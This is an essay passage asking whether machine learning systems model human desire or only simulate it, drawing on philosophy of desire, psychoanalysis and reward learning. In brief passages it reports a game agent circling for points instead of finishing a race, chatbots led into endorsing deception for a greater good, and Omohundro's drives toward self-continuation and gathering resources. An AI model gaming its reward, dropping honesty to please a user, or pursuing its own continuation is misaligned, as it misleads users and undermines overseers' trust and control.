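# Can machine learning systems model human desire, or only simulate it?

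## What desire is, and what it would mean to model it

Machine learning systems are computer programs that find patterns in examples and use them to make predictions or choose actions. Many of the examples now record what people buy, watch and write, and which of two answers they call better. Companies use these systems to guess what a person wants and then supply it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much of a person's desire such a system captures. It may contain some working account of why she chooses as she does, or it may only reproduce her choices.

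Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if we use a machine that acts too fast for us to stop it, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner by making more than anyone will buy. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games and then wins a real war by the games' scoring, at the cost of the country's survival. He compared such cases to W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

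In all of these cases a person states the purpose badly. Engineers today often have the machine infer the purpose from human behaviour instead. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that this leads back to Wiener's imitation. The people in the data may differ from the people the machine will serve. Some of what moves them never gets into the data. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, or to pick the first option. Collecting more data of the same kind removes none of these distortions. The argument assumes that there is something real that the data can miss, and philosophers have several accounts of what that is.

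### Desire, preference, drive and values

Consider a woman who is trying to lose weight and who eats a slice of cake every evening at about nine.

A desire is a state of wanting something, which disposes a person to act, feel and attend in certain ways. A woman who wants cake at nine in the evening goes to the fridge, enjoys the thought of it, and keeps thinking about it while she tries to read. She still wants to be thinner, though that desire seldom shows at that hour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are playing some part in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. A camera in her kitchen would record plenty of evidence of her desire for cake and almost none of her desire to be thinner.

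To prefer one option to another is to want it more. With cake and an apple in front of her at nine, she prefers the cake. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. On that definition, choosing the cake each night is enough to show that she prefers it. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. Guala's *Preferences* rejects both the behavioural and the mental reading, and treats a preference as a disposition that depends on what a person believes and can have different underlying causes.

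People's comparisons also depend on how the question is asked. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets with almost the same expected value, around $4, but different top prizes and worst losses. People tended to choose one bet but often bid more for the right to play the other. The dieter's comparisons can also conflict, because one slice makes no noticeable difference to her weight. On any evening she can prefer cake to no cake, and still prefer a year without cake to a year with it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a purer version of this problem, in which a person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person can receive $10,000 for turning it up one step, but can never turn it down. Each step adds a negligible amount of pain and so looks worth taking, but in the end the person would gladly give back all the money to return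 to zero. Similarly, even a perfect record of the dieter's nightly comparisons could lead a machine to predict wrongly that she prefers the year with cake.

A drive is a push to act that arises from a bodily need such as hunger. (Psychoanalysts use the word differently.) If she skipped lunch, hunger pushes her towards food in general, and cake happens to be in the house. After a heavy dinner the hunger is gone, but she may still want the cake.

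Values are what a person considers worth wanting, which for the dieter means health or keeping a promise to herself. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) is the classic treatment of the difference between wanting a thing and valuing it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that what makes us persons is the ability to form second-order desires, which are desires about our own desires. The dieter has one when she wishes she did not want cake. This wish need not express a value, since she may want to be rid of the craving only because she wants to fit into a dress.

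These differences begin to matter when a machine acts on her behalf. Suppose a home assistant orders her groceries. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out several things it could follow. It could follow her instruction ("the usual") or the intention behind it. It could follow her revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour shows, and order cake every week. It could follow the preferences she would have if she were rational and well informed, though she might still want cake. It could serve her interests, whatever she says. Or it could follow values, by which Gabriel means what the assistant morally ought to do according to a person or a society, which is broader than what she herself thinks worth wanting. He is particularly sceptical of revealed preferences, because people choose things that harm them and people with few opportunities learn to want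 less.

### Theories of desire

Philosophers largely agree about what a desire usually does. They disagree about which of its effects make it a desire.

According to the most widely held theory, the action theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A person who craves mangoes but cannot face a trip to the shop still has this disposition, because she would fetch one if it were easier. The definition mentions belief because otherwise a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Even so, Dennis Stampe found a counterexample in a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and who gets so nervous about it that she serves in just that way. Nobody would say that she wanted to double-fault. Some defenders reply that a desire must have the function of producing action,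 which a nervous belief does not. There are also desires that no action could serve, such as a wish never to have been born, and defenders of the theory tend to reclassify these as mere wishes.

A rival theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supports this theory by imagining creatures that could feel but never act, and that would still seem to want what pleased them. The main objection is that pleasure seems to be caused by satisfying a desire, and a cause is distinct from its effect. The two theories can disagree about the dieter. If she no longer enjoys the cake at all but keeps fetching it, she desires it on the action theory but not on the pleasure theory. Her shopping receipts would look the same whether or not she enjoyed it.

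Socrates perhaps thought that to want something is to believe it good. A dieter who wants cake but believes it is bad for her is an obvious problem for this view. Stampe and Graham Oddie have a subtler version, on which a desire is more like a perception. The cake looks good to her, much as a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. In T. M. Scanlon's sense, a person desires something when the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to whatever counts in its favour. This fits the dieter's craving for cake very well. It fits her standing wish to be thinner less well, though Scanlon offered it only as a sufficient condition for desire. A critic can add that desire also steers attention in other ways, since someone who wants a team to win notices all news of the match, including news that gives no reason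 to want the win.

The theory that bears most directly on machines comes from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who took his evidence from neuroscience. He proposes that for an organism to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process in which certain outcomes strengthen the tendencies that led to them. When the dieter tastes the cake, her brain's representation of it sets off a learning signal that strengthens the habits of opening the fridge and sitting down with a plate. On Schroeder's theory, her desire is that representation's capacity to set off the signal. The walk to the fridge, the enjoyment and the wandering thoughts are only normal effects of the desire.

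It follows that a creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. Schroeder defends this conclusion, which sounds outlandish to most people, by arguing that desire may be a natural kind, something whose nature science has to discover, and that the discovery may overturn what everyone associates with the word. Leonard Katz raises a different difficulty in his review of Schroeder's 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Because the wish for food rises and falls with appetite, Schroeder ends up treating it as a mere means to unconscious standing desires for the right levels of blood sugar, salt and so on. Katz finds this a stretch, since a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll. Schroeder kept the central idea in *In Praise of Desire*, a later book with Nomy Arpaly.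 According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that neither a push to act nor pleasure is essential to desire, and that the dopamine system implements the reward system in humans and many other animals. That wording seems to leave room for a reward system made of something else.

Other philosophers don't define desire by a single feature. Functionalists hold that a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the usual roles in action, feeling and thought. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson, hold that a creature has a desire when its behaviour as a whole makes it reasonable to interpret it as having one. They don't require any particular inner state, so they have less reason than others to look inside a machine before deciding what it wants.

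### Simulating, modelling and having a desire

Claims about machines and human desire come in three strengths. A machine simulates the dieter's desire if it reproduces the choices and statements that the desire produces, whatever goes on inside the machine. A one-line program that prints "cake" every evening at nine would do that and would almost never be wrong. A machine models her desire if it represents what produces those choices well enough to predict them when her situation or body changes, or when she reflects on what she wants. A machine has the desire if it wants cake itself.

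Having a desire is different from being able to model it. A dietitian who has just eaten can accurately predict a client's craving without sharing it, while the client who feels the craving may predict it badly. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be hungry or a time when they would not. Their choices should have depended on their appetite when they would eat, but their appetite when choosing also had a significant effect. They misjudged their own desire a week ahead because they reasoned from how hungry they were that day.

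Most theories of desire give some reason to test for modelling under changed conditions. A disposition includes what a person would do in situations that have never arisen. A dieter whose craving takes her to the fridge tonight would go to the corner shop if the fridge were empty, but a record of her evenings shows only the trips to the fridge. So the test of whether a machine models her desire or only simulates it is whether its predictions stay accurate after a change that its data did not contain.

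The simplest change is to put her in a new situation. Suppose she spends a week at her sister's house, where there is ice cream but no cake. The one-line program still prints "cake". A system that represents her liking for something sweet at the end of the day would predict ice cream. Predicting choices in new situations is hard for any machine that learns from behaviour because, as Gabriel points out, behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face, and some of the most important choices, such as those in emergencies, are rare.

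Her body can change too, if she has the flu, eats a late lunch or takes a drug that dulls her appetite. Even small changes affect what people choose to eat. *Predicting Hunger* concerned snacks, while the field studies in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* concerned whole lunches. In one of them, orders placed in advance came to about 100 calories less than orders for immediate eating, a difference of roughly ten per cent. In another, the researchers deliberately delayed some cafeteria orders, and the reduction was about five per cent and only marginally significant. These effects are modest and mix hunger with impatience, but they show that a system trained only on lunchtime orders would be slightly wrong about what the same people would order in the morning.

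Changes that come from reflection are the hardest to predict. The dieter might look back over a month of eating cake and resolve to stop, or decide that life is short and abandon the diet. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that the desires whose satisfaction makes a person better off are those that would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. To know which of hers would survive, a machine would need some grasp of her values. But there may be no fact about this until she reflects. Psychologists in the tradition of Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that preferences are constructed, meaning that people partly make them up as they answer. If her verdict on cake forms only when she reflects, even a perfect model could only give probabilities, so a wrong prediction on this part of the test is weaker evidence against modelling than a wrong prediction at the sister's house.

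Systems can pass the test to different degrees, and passing doesn't settle whether a machine has desires, since the dietitian passes without feeling any craving. The test works only if the change is new to the machine, because a system with records of ten thousand other dieters' holidays and illnesses might otherwise pass by looking up the closest match.

"Simulating desire" here has the everyday sense of reproducing the outward signs of desire, with or without an underlying model. Scientists use "simulation" differently. When they simulate the climate or an epidemic, they take a model and compute, step by step, what follows from it, so the simulation depends on having a model.

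### How machines learn from people

The basic method is learning from examples. Wiener described an early case, a checkers program that scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. Between games, it used its record to work out which weights would have fitted the games it won, as against those it lost or drew, and then played with the new weights. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Modern systems adjust far more numbers, but they still do so to bring the machine's output closer to a record. When people have labelled the examples with the right answers, the method is called supervised learning.

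A machine can fit its examples by memorising them, so researchers hold some back and score it on those. Suppose they train a system on 300 of the dieter's evenings, chosen at random from one year, and test it on the other 65. The one-line program would do very well on this test, because the 65 evenings are new to the system but of the same kind as the rest. The week at her sister's would test it on an unfamiliar kind of data, which researchers call "out of distribution". Wiener's checkers program had a similar weakness. It applied one strategy throughout the game, which worked well while the board was full but badly near the end, when few pieces were left and position mattered more than attack. A system that only simulates desire can therefore score highly on held-back data of the familiar kind.

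Reinforcement learning starts from a goal, expressed as a reward function that gives each situation or action a number for how much it is wanted. The machine tries actions, receives a number after each, and adjusts itself to collect the highest total over time. The resulting rule for what to do in each situation is its policy. A badly chosen reward function leads to the same problem as Wiener's bottle factory, on a smaller scale. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, a machine rewarded for a high score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

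The dieter's case shows why the difference between the two rules matters. Her policy is "at nine, take cake from the fridge". A machine that copied it would have no instruction to follow if the fridge were empty. A machine could instead have a reward function for her that gives 5 points for something sweet, 2 for an apple, and minus 4 for a trip to the shop. With cake in the house, cake wins by 5 to 2. With no cake, going to the shop for something sweet scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the apple wins. At her sister's, the ice cream wins. These three numbers can be used to predict her choices on evenings that nobody has recorded. The philosopher John Pollock used a similar contrast to argue that desires are more basic than preferences. He estimated that about three hundred facts about desires could generate at least a billion billion pairwise preferences that would otherwise have to be stored separately.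 But many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a wrong one can predict every evening at home and fail everywhere else.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, and they write by making such predictions one after another. A language model asked what a dieter wants at nine in the evening will give a plausible reply, because many people have written about evenings like that. Developers then usually add training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second system (a reward model) learns to score answers as those people would, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The people supply preferences in the strict sense, which are comparisons between two texts, perhaps made in a hurry. Rodemann and colleagues count this among the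 methods that fit a machine to observed behaviour, with the distortions that result.

People also answer the same question differently at different times, which limits how well anyone can predict their answers. Test–retest reliability measures how closely people agree with their own earlier answers. Suppose that the dieter, asked whether she wants cake, gives her usual answer nine times in ten and the opposite at random the rest of the time. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A forecaster who always predicts her usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than her own answers match, and on these assumptions nobody can do better. But if she gives her unusual answers on days when she skipped lunch, they are not random, and a forecaster who knew when she last ate could beat 90 per cent.

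## The argument that desire belongs only to living, speaking beings

A forecaster who knew when the dieter last ate could predict more accurately than one who did not, and a machine with even more data might do better still. Some philosophers and psychoanalysts think that no amount of data would be enough, because desire depends on having a body, a childhood or a life among other people who speak. Some of them conclude that a machine cannot have desires of its own, and others that it cannot model ours, which is a separate claim and needs its own support.

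### Lacan on need, demand and desire

Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who used linguistics to reinterpret Freud, distinguished need, demand and desire, which ordinary speech runs together. A need is bodily, and an object such as milk satisfies it. Human infants cannot feed themselves, so they cry for someone else to feed them. Someone, typically the mother, interprets the cry, which turns it into a demand, an appeal to a person. The child soon wants her love as well as her milk. However much milk she gives, the child cannot be sure of her love, because she is sometimes out, tired or thinking about someone else. Desire, for Lacan, is what remains unsatisfied after the feeding. Kingston University's *Desire* quotes him as saying that it takes shape "in the margin in which demand rips away from need".

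Lacan held that because children learn to want through other people, a person's desire is "the desire of the Other". The Other is his term for language, law and custom taken together, which a child first meets in whoever looks after it. People want to be wanted, and they want what others seem to want, without ever being certain what that is. He also held that no object satisfies desire. Each object seems to promise an elusive something, which he called *objet petit a*, and then turns out to lack it. On this view the dieter's cake is bound to disappoint her slightly. She may blame the bakery, or the fact that she is eating alone. Lacan called such explanations fantasies, because they imply that a better cake on a better evening would have satisfied her. On his account, an analysis ends when the patient accepts that the missing thing never existed.

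Psychoanalysts also use the word "drive" in their own way. Freud distinguished human sexual drives from animal instincts because a drive takes its form from a person's history. Lacan added that a drive circles around its object and gets its satisfaction from the circling, according to Kingston University's *Drive*. The pressure of a drive is constant, unlike hunger, which comes and goes. No Subject's *Subject of the drive* quotes Lacan as saying that the mouth involved in the oral drive "is not satisfied by food". Hunger would explain the dieter eating cake after skipping lunch, but if she picks at the cake all evening after a heavy dinner, without much enjoying any mouthful, a Lacanian would suspect a drive.

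Applied to machines, the argument goes roughly like this:

- Human desire is what remains when a helpless creature has to express its bodily needs to another person, who interprets them in language.
- A machine has no bodily needs and has never depended on anyone's love.
- Therefore a machine has no desire of the human kind.

The conclusion follows if Lacan is right about where desire comes from, but his evidence is hard to assess because he drew on what patients said in analysis, and other analysts interpret such speech differently. Dogs and infants too young to speak go after things and seem pleased to get them, which is enough for desire according to several of the theories in the previous section. Lacan would say they have needs rather than desires. To that extent the dispute is about the meaning of "desire", and a machine could lack desire in Lacan's sense while having it in the action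 theorist's sense.

Another question is whether a mental state depends on its history. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact physical copy of him. He denied that the copy would have thoughts, because it had never learned its words from the things they stand for. Many philosophers find this hard to believe of something that would talk and behave exactly as Davidson did. If they are right, humans come to have desires by being born and raised, but something else might acquire them another way. If Davidson is right, a machine's history matters, and a language model does have a history with human words, though an odd one.

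### Putting a chatbot on the couch

McAleer and Wojtulewicz (2019) make the most literal version of the claim about origins in *Why Technoscience Cannot Reproduce Human Desire According to Lacanian Thomism*. They argue that a mother's attention is never wholly the child's, because she has desires that her own mother and family helped to form, and that the child's desire grows around what she holds back. Robots come from "engineers and accountants, not mothers", so they can at most imitate human desire, though the paper allows that an AI might one day be self-aware and have its own structure of desire. Half of the case is Catholic theology, which draws on the Jesuit philosopher Erich Przywara and on Mary as the mother of God, and it will not persuade readers who don't share that theology. The Lacanian half leaves it unclear why only a being that someone gave birth to could stand in the child's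 relation to a carer, since in Lacan's scheme "mother" is largely a position, held by whoever answers the child's cry.

They also argue that people change their idea of what a human being is when they build machines in their own image, so the original shifts while they are copying it. This seems right, but it implies only that a model of human desire would go out of date, not that building one is impossible.

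Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, instead tried treating a language model as a subject to see what they would learn. They took InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and mapped it onto Freud's division of the mind. The model's initial training on internet text stood for the id, the store of unruly wishes. The training on human ratings stood for the superego, which enforces the rules. The interface and the user's instructions stood for the ego, which has to decide what to do.

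They then interviewed three chatbots built on the model. One of them, Ali, was instructed to be truthful and at first maintained that no scenario could justify deception. The interviewer asked what would follow if someone told a chatbot to avoid categorical statements, then asked a series of leading questions, several beginning with "and". Ali eventually agreed that it could be ethical to make a chatbot lie, and added, without being prompted, that the greater good would justify the means. Maria, which was instructed to avoid harm above all, agreed that it would tell the truth even if that hurt someone.

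Magee and colleagues interpret this as a "desire for desire", a phrase they take from Lacan. On their reading, the bot wants nothing in particular until a person supplies something to want, and it then tries to work out what the person would like. Yet in the same discussion they write that such a system "has no desire – it simply acts and responds". They acknowledge this tension, and describe their method as closer to speculative media analysis than to treatment. Their interviews show how easily a model of that period dropped a stated commitment to fit the conversation, but the transcripts can also be explained more simply by the model's training. Its developers trained it to continue text in ways that human raters liked, and agreeing with a leading question is an easy way to do that.

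The comparison with the id has another weakness. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, use the same Freudian scheme but point out that language models lack the biological drives that make up Freud's id. Human drives reach the model only through what people have written. Freud's id pushes a person to act, but a record of other people's urges may not push a model to do anything. Mossakowski and Grass suggest a second, internal source of motivation. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, tendencies that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called "basic AI drives". These drives serve some further goal, though, so they resemble neither hunger nor the circling Lacan describes.

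Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, think Magee and colleagues are wrong to psychoanalyse the chatbot rather than its users. In psychoanalysis, people become subjects through being born into language, their early experiences and the repression of painful ones, and none of this applies to a chatbot. Black and Johanssen instead use Lacan to study users, who treat the machine as what Lacan called the "subject supposed to know", the position in which a patient puts an analyst. When users try to trick it into breaking its rules, Black and Johanssen see them as provoking an authority to find out whether it is there.

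One of their cases is a conversation with Liv, a Meta chatbot, that the journalist Karen Attiah published. Liv described itself as black and queer, although it had told another user that it had Italian-American roots. When Attiah challenged it, it admitted the inconsistency and asked whether the admission disgusted her. Black and Johanssen see each side trying to guess what the other wants, and they trace such replies to what developers think users want to see. This explanation leaves all the desire with humans, which fits Lacan better than an automated subject does. Black and Johanssen's evidence is a few published conversations, their own chat with ChatGPT and enthusiastic social media posts, and other readings would fit it equally well.

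Lacan's account supports doubts about whether a chatbot has desires more than doubts about whether it could model them. He thought that people cannot say what they desire, which suggests that a machine trained on what they say will miss it. But analysts also work almost entirely from speech. They listen for slips, repetitions and things left out, and a machine could look for patterns in those too. If people also learn what to want from the language around them, then a system trained on a vast amount of that language has some of the right material for modelling desire.

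### Li and Li's simulations

Two researchers at the Shanghai Mental Health Center have tried to write Lacan's scheme as a program. Li and Li (2023), in *Return to Lacan*, start from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism constantly predicts what it will sense. The organism cannot observe the true state of the world, so it keeps a belief about that state, and changes the belief when its predictions fail. A quantity called free energy measures the failure:

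F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o|s)]

Here P(s) is the organism's belief about each possible state before it observes anything, and Q(s) is its belief afterwards. The first term measures how far the belief has moved. The second is large when the actual observation, o, is unlikely under the new belief. Suppose the dieter is 80 per cent sure there is cake in the house, and then sees an empty cake box in the bin. She thinks she would see that box with probability 0.1 if there were still cake, and 0.9 if there were none. If she keeps her old belief, F is about 1.86. If she lowers her confidence to 31 per cent, the value given by Bayes's rule, F falls to about 1.35, the lowest possible in this case. She can also act. The theory assigns her a preferred state of the world, and she favours the plan whose predicted results come closest to it and leave her least uncertain about what she will observe.

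Lacan divided mental life into the Imaginary (images of oneself and the world), the Symbolic (language and social rules) and the Real (whatever escapes both). Li and Li give each its own active-inference unit and let errors in one spread to the other two. They take *objet petit a* to correspond to the prediction error that no organism can fully remove, because it cannot observe the world directly.

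In their first simulation, the Symbolic unit starts in state 0 and prefers state 4, which stands for a life event that went against expectations. The other two units fluctuate with it over 15 time steps, which Li and Li compare to the way such an event can upset a person's emotions and sense of her own body. In a second simulation, two agents each infer the other's Symbolic state and adopt it as their own preference, which is Li and Li's version of desiring what the other desires. Starting from identical conditions, the agents sometimes converge quickly in all three units and sometimes only in part. With three agents, where A desires B, B desires C and C desires A, A sometimes converges with C without aiming to.

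These results depend heavily on what Li and Li built into the model. They instructed the agents to copy each other's states, so some convergence was to be expected, and the errors spread between units because they had connected the units. The state "4" does not stand for cake or anything else a person might want. Li and Li call the assignment of the three orders to brain regions intuitive, and they did not fit the model to human data. The model also leaves out the part of Lacan's theory that is hardest to compute. Two of its agents could match perfectly, which Li and Li liken to a complete fulfilment that Lacan thought impossible after birth.

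Li and Li (2024), in *Enabling self-identification in intelligent agent*, add language. A small neural network plays an infant, which has an intention and produces a sound, and ChatGPT plays the mother, who interprets the sound as a particular need. The network adjusts its sounds, which narrows the gap between its intention and ChatGPT's response. Casting a language model as the mother is interesting because McAleer and Wojtulewicz stress that machines have no mothers. But the simulated infant has intentions from the start, and training teaches it to express them precisely. Lacan's child never learns to do this, and for Lacan desire is what the mother's interpretation fails to meet. In the terms of the previous section, Li and Li have represented a theory of what produces desire, and nobody has yet checked whether it predicts what any person does.

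### Dreyfus on bodies and needs

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought a machine would fail much earlier, at noticing what matters. He started from the fact that any situation contains endless facts, nearly all of them irrelevant. In checkers, only the colour and position of the pieces count, so a program can ignore their size and temperature. Understanding the sentence "the book is in the pen", by contrast, requires knowing that books fit in playpens and rarely in fountain pens, and a letter to The New York Review of Books argued that even this could be wrong in a James Bond film.

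People rarely search through a list to find the relevant facts. A dieter who walks into her kitchen at nine notices the cake rather than the colour of the tiles, because she is hungry and can reach the fridge. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus concluded that a computer, with no needs and no body, has nothing to make one fact stand out from another. He complained that AI researchers had inherited from Plato and Descartes the idea that the body gets in the way of intelligence, and he titled one chapter "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs". Following the philosopher Samuel Todes, he held that people often don't know what they need until something satisfies them. The dieter might not realise that she wanted company until a friend rings and she forgets about the cake. A machine whose programmer has listed its goals in advance cannot discover a need in this way.

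Much of this applied to the programs of his day, which worked from facts and rules that programmers wrote down. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later contrasted that approach with systems that simulate networks of neurons and learn. Dreyfus wrote in *Speaking the language of the computer* that conversation in ordinary language was possible in principle, but there were good reasons to doubt that the techniques then in use would ever achieve or even approach it. Chatbots now hold such conversations, and they usually understand sentences like the one about the pen. They have no needs of their own, but they learned what matters from text by people who do. This suggests that a system may not need a body to predict what will matter to someone else, even if a body may be necessary for things to matter in the first place.

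The sociologist Harry Collins made a similar argument long before chatbots could talk this well. In *Embedded or embodied?*, Collins accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions, but thought Dreyfus had wrongly separated formal knowledge, which computers could have, from the informal knowledge of society. He emphasized the case of a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine, a woman blind from birth who had cerebral palsy and could hardly use her hands. She had learned about the world largely from books read aloud to her, and could talk about it fluently. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, with feelings, needs and a front and a back. He was right, so her case shows only that people can learn a great deal about what matters to others with much less bodily experience than usual.

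Dreyfus's argument still has some force against systems that try to model desire. Text and purchase records contain what people noticed and thought worth recording. If a woman never writes down that she skipped lunch, a machine given only her diary lacks the fact that explains her evening. Sensors might supply it. His point about discovered needs is harder to answer. If only the friend's call gives the dieter's restlessness a definite object, there was no wish for company to detect an hour earlier. A system that had followed thousands of people might still predict that restless evenings will often end this way.

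### Searle's storm

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us all drenched. He thought it equally mistaken to expect a simulation of love or pain to be love or pain. He argued that a program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, and the same program could run on silicon or be carried out by a person with pencil and paper. But a mental state depends on the causal powers of the brain, much as digestion depends on the chemistry of the stomach. On this view, running a program can never be enough for having a desire, however closely its output resembles what someone with the desire would say.

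Searle was talking about having desires, and his storm example counts against the claim that machines can't model them. A good storm simulation contains equations for air pressure, moisture and heat, and predicts conditions that nobody has yet seen. It models the storm in the sense of the previous section, although it makes nothing wet. A machine could model the dieter's craving in the same way, and Searle would have no objection.

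Functionalists dispute the storm comparison. Rain has to be water, but other things are defined by what they do. A computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. The question is whether desire is more like rain or more like addition. A functionalist can point out that a desire is partly what leads someone to the fridge, and that a machine could have a state that led it to buy real cake through a grocery order. Searle considered a similar reply, in which engineers put the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, and answered that the cameras would only feed it more symbols. The storm example can't settle the dispute, because it persuades only those who already think that desire is made of something in particular.

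### Whether reward-trained systems have desires

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to search for the right inner ingredient. In *True Believers* (1981) he described the "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what serves those desires. We do this with other people all the time, and it is also the practical way to play against a chess computer, since assuming that the machine wants to protect its queen is much easier than tracing its circuits. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to find out. He added that attributing desires must help us make the prediction. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we could predict that it will stay there without giving it any desires.

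The chatbot interviews are a small test of this view. Anyone who assumed that Ali had a firm desire never to deceive would have made a wrong prediction within a few questions. Assuming that it desired to go along with the interviewer would have worked better. But that assumption may not gain anything over saying that the system continues conversations in the usual way, so a Dennettian could reasonably be undecided about Ali. There would be a stronger case for attributing desire to a more recent system that pursued a goal through many obstacles.

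The other theories of desire have different implications for systems trained by reward, such as the boat that went in circles collecting points. On the action theory, much depends on what the boat learned. If the engineers moved the targets, a boat that had learned only a sequence of turns would keep circling in empty water, while one that represented the targets as a source of points would steer to their new location. The case for saying that the second boat wants points would be roughly as strong as the case for saying that a mouse wants cheese, provided that the boat's internal estimates count as beliefs.

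The pleasure theory is harder to satisfy. Researchers borrowed the word "reward" from psychology, but that is no evidence that a higher number feels good. The boat might act without feeling anything, unlike Strawson's creatures, which feel but never act. If it feels nothing, then it has no desires on this theory. Whether it feels anything depends on what consciousness requires, which a theory of desire cannot tell us.

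A chatbot will say that health is good, so on the view attributed to Socrates the question is whether it believes what it says. Scanlon's condition is that the thought of the thing keeps returning in a favourable light. A basic chatbot computes nothing between messages, so no thought of cake comes back to it while it is trying to do something else. Language models do have a mechanism that engineers call attention, which may seem to meet this condition, but it weighs the words already in the text when the system computes the next one.

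Schroeder's learning theory is perhaps the most favourable to machine desire, since it defines desire in terms of representations that drive reward-based learning. But when a chatbot is trained, a separate reward model usually scores its answers, so the representation that drives the learning is outside the system that learns. Developers also normally stop the learning before the public uses the chatbot. A follower of Schroeder might then have to say that the whole training apparatus had desires for a few weeks and the finished product has none, which some will take as a reason to doubt the theory. Functionalists can say that such systems have some of the roles of desire but not others, and that there is no sharp line between having desires and lacking them.

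If one of the favourable verdicts is right, the boat would want points and a chatbot might want good ratings, but neither would learn anything about the dieter from having that desire.

There is one serious reason to think that having desires and modelling them are connected. Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, hold that people understand one another largely by imagining themselves in the other's place and using their own minds to simulate what the other thinks and feels. If this were the only way to predict a craving, a machine that had never wanted anything could not do it. But a dietitian who has just eaten can predict a client's craving without simulating it. Simulation is also unreliable, as Read and van Leeuwen's experiment with snacks showed.

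### Whether predicting people requires modelling them

Language models learn only to predict text, and some AI researchers think this is enough to force them to model the people who wrote it. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. A system that could reliably predict the next word would have to have followed the clues. Similarly, to continue a diary entry that reads "I skipped lunch today, and by nine o'clock" well, a system needs something that functions like knowledge of how hunger builds and how it affects good intentions. According to this argument, shortcuts eventually stop improving prediction, and a system can then do better only by representing whatever produced the text.

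On the other side, Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to probability without meaning anything by them. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since a system might mean nothing by its words and have no wish to communicate, yet still represent how hunger affects a dieter.

A more direct objection is that the argument concerns near-perfect prediction, which actual systems do not achieve. Much ordinary prose is predictable from its surface, so a system can score well on average while failing in the few places that require understanding what somebody wants. Accurate prediction can also come from a wrong model. Ptolemy's astronomy used circles upon circles that do not exist, yet it predicted the planets' positions tolerably well for over a thousand years because the planets kept moving as they always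 had.

Written accounts of desire can also differ from what people want. Novelists give their characters cravings that suit the plot, and people who keep food diaries may leave out a second helping. A perfect predictor of all this writing would have to represent the writers, including what they were willing to put down. To model what the dieter wants, it would also have to separate the craving from the account of it, and next-word prediction does not directly reward this. It might learn to do so anyway, because writers who hide a second helping do so in recognisable ways. Argument alone cannot determine how far any particular system has learned to make this separation, and researchers have begun to test it by changing the situation and checking whether the predictions hold.

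## The argument that human values are too complex to reduce to preferences

To test a system's predictions, researchers first have to decide what the system should represent, and most choose preferences, meaning that a person wants one option more than another, perhaps by some amount. Critics often reply that human values are too complex for this, which tends to run several claims together. Values have many parts, and leaving one out may ruin the result. Some pairs of options can't be placed on a single scale. People judge their own desires. Circumstances shape preferences, which may make them bad guides. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and they have different implications for whether a machine can model desire.

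### Values with many parts

Suppose the dieter meets a genie and wishes to be thinner. A serious illness would grant her wish. She didn't mention her health because she never imagined that anyone would overlook it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, gave a similar example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and hurls her body into the air, which fulfils the wish. A wish that also mentioned her survival would still allow terrible burns.

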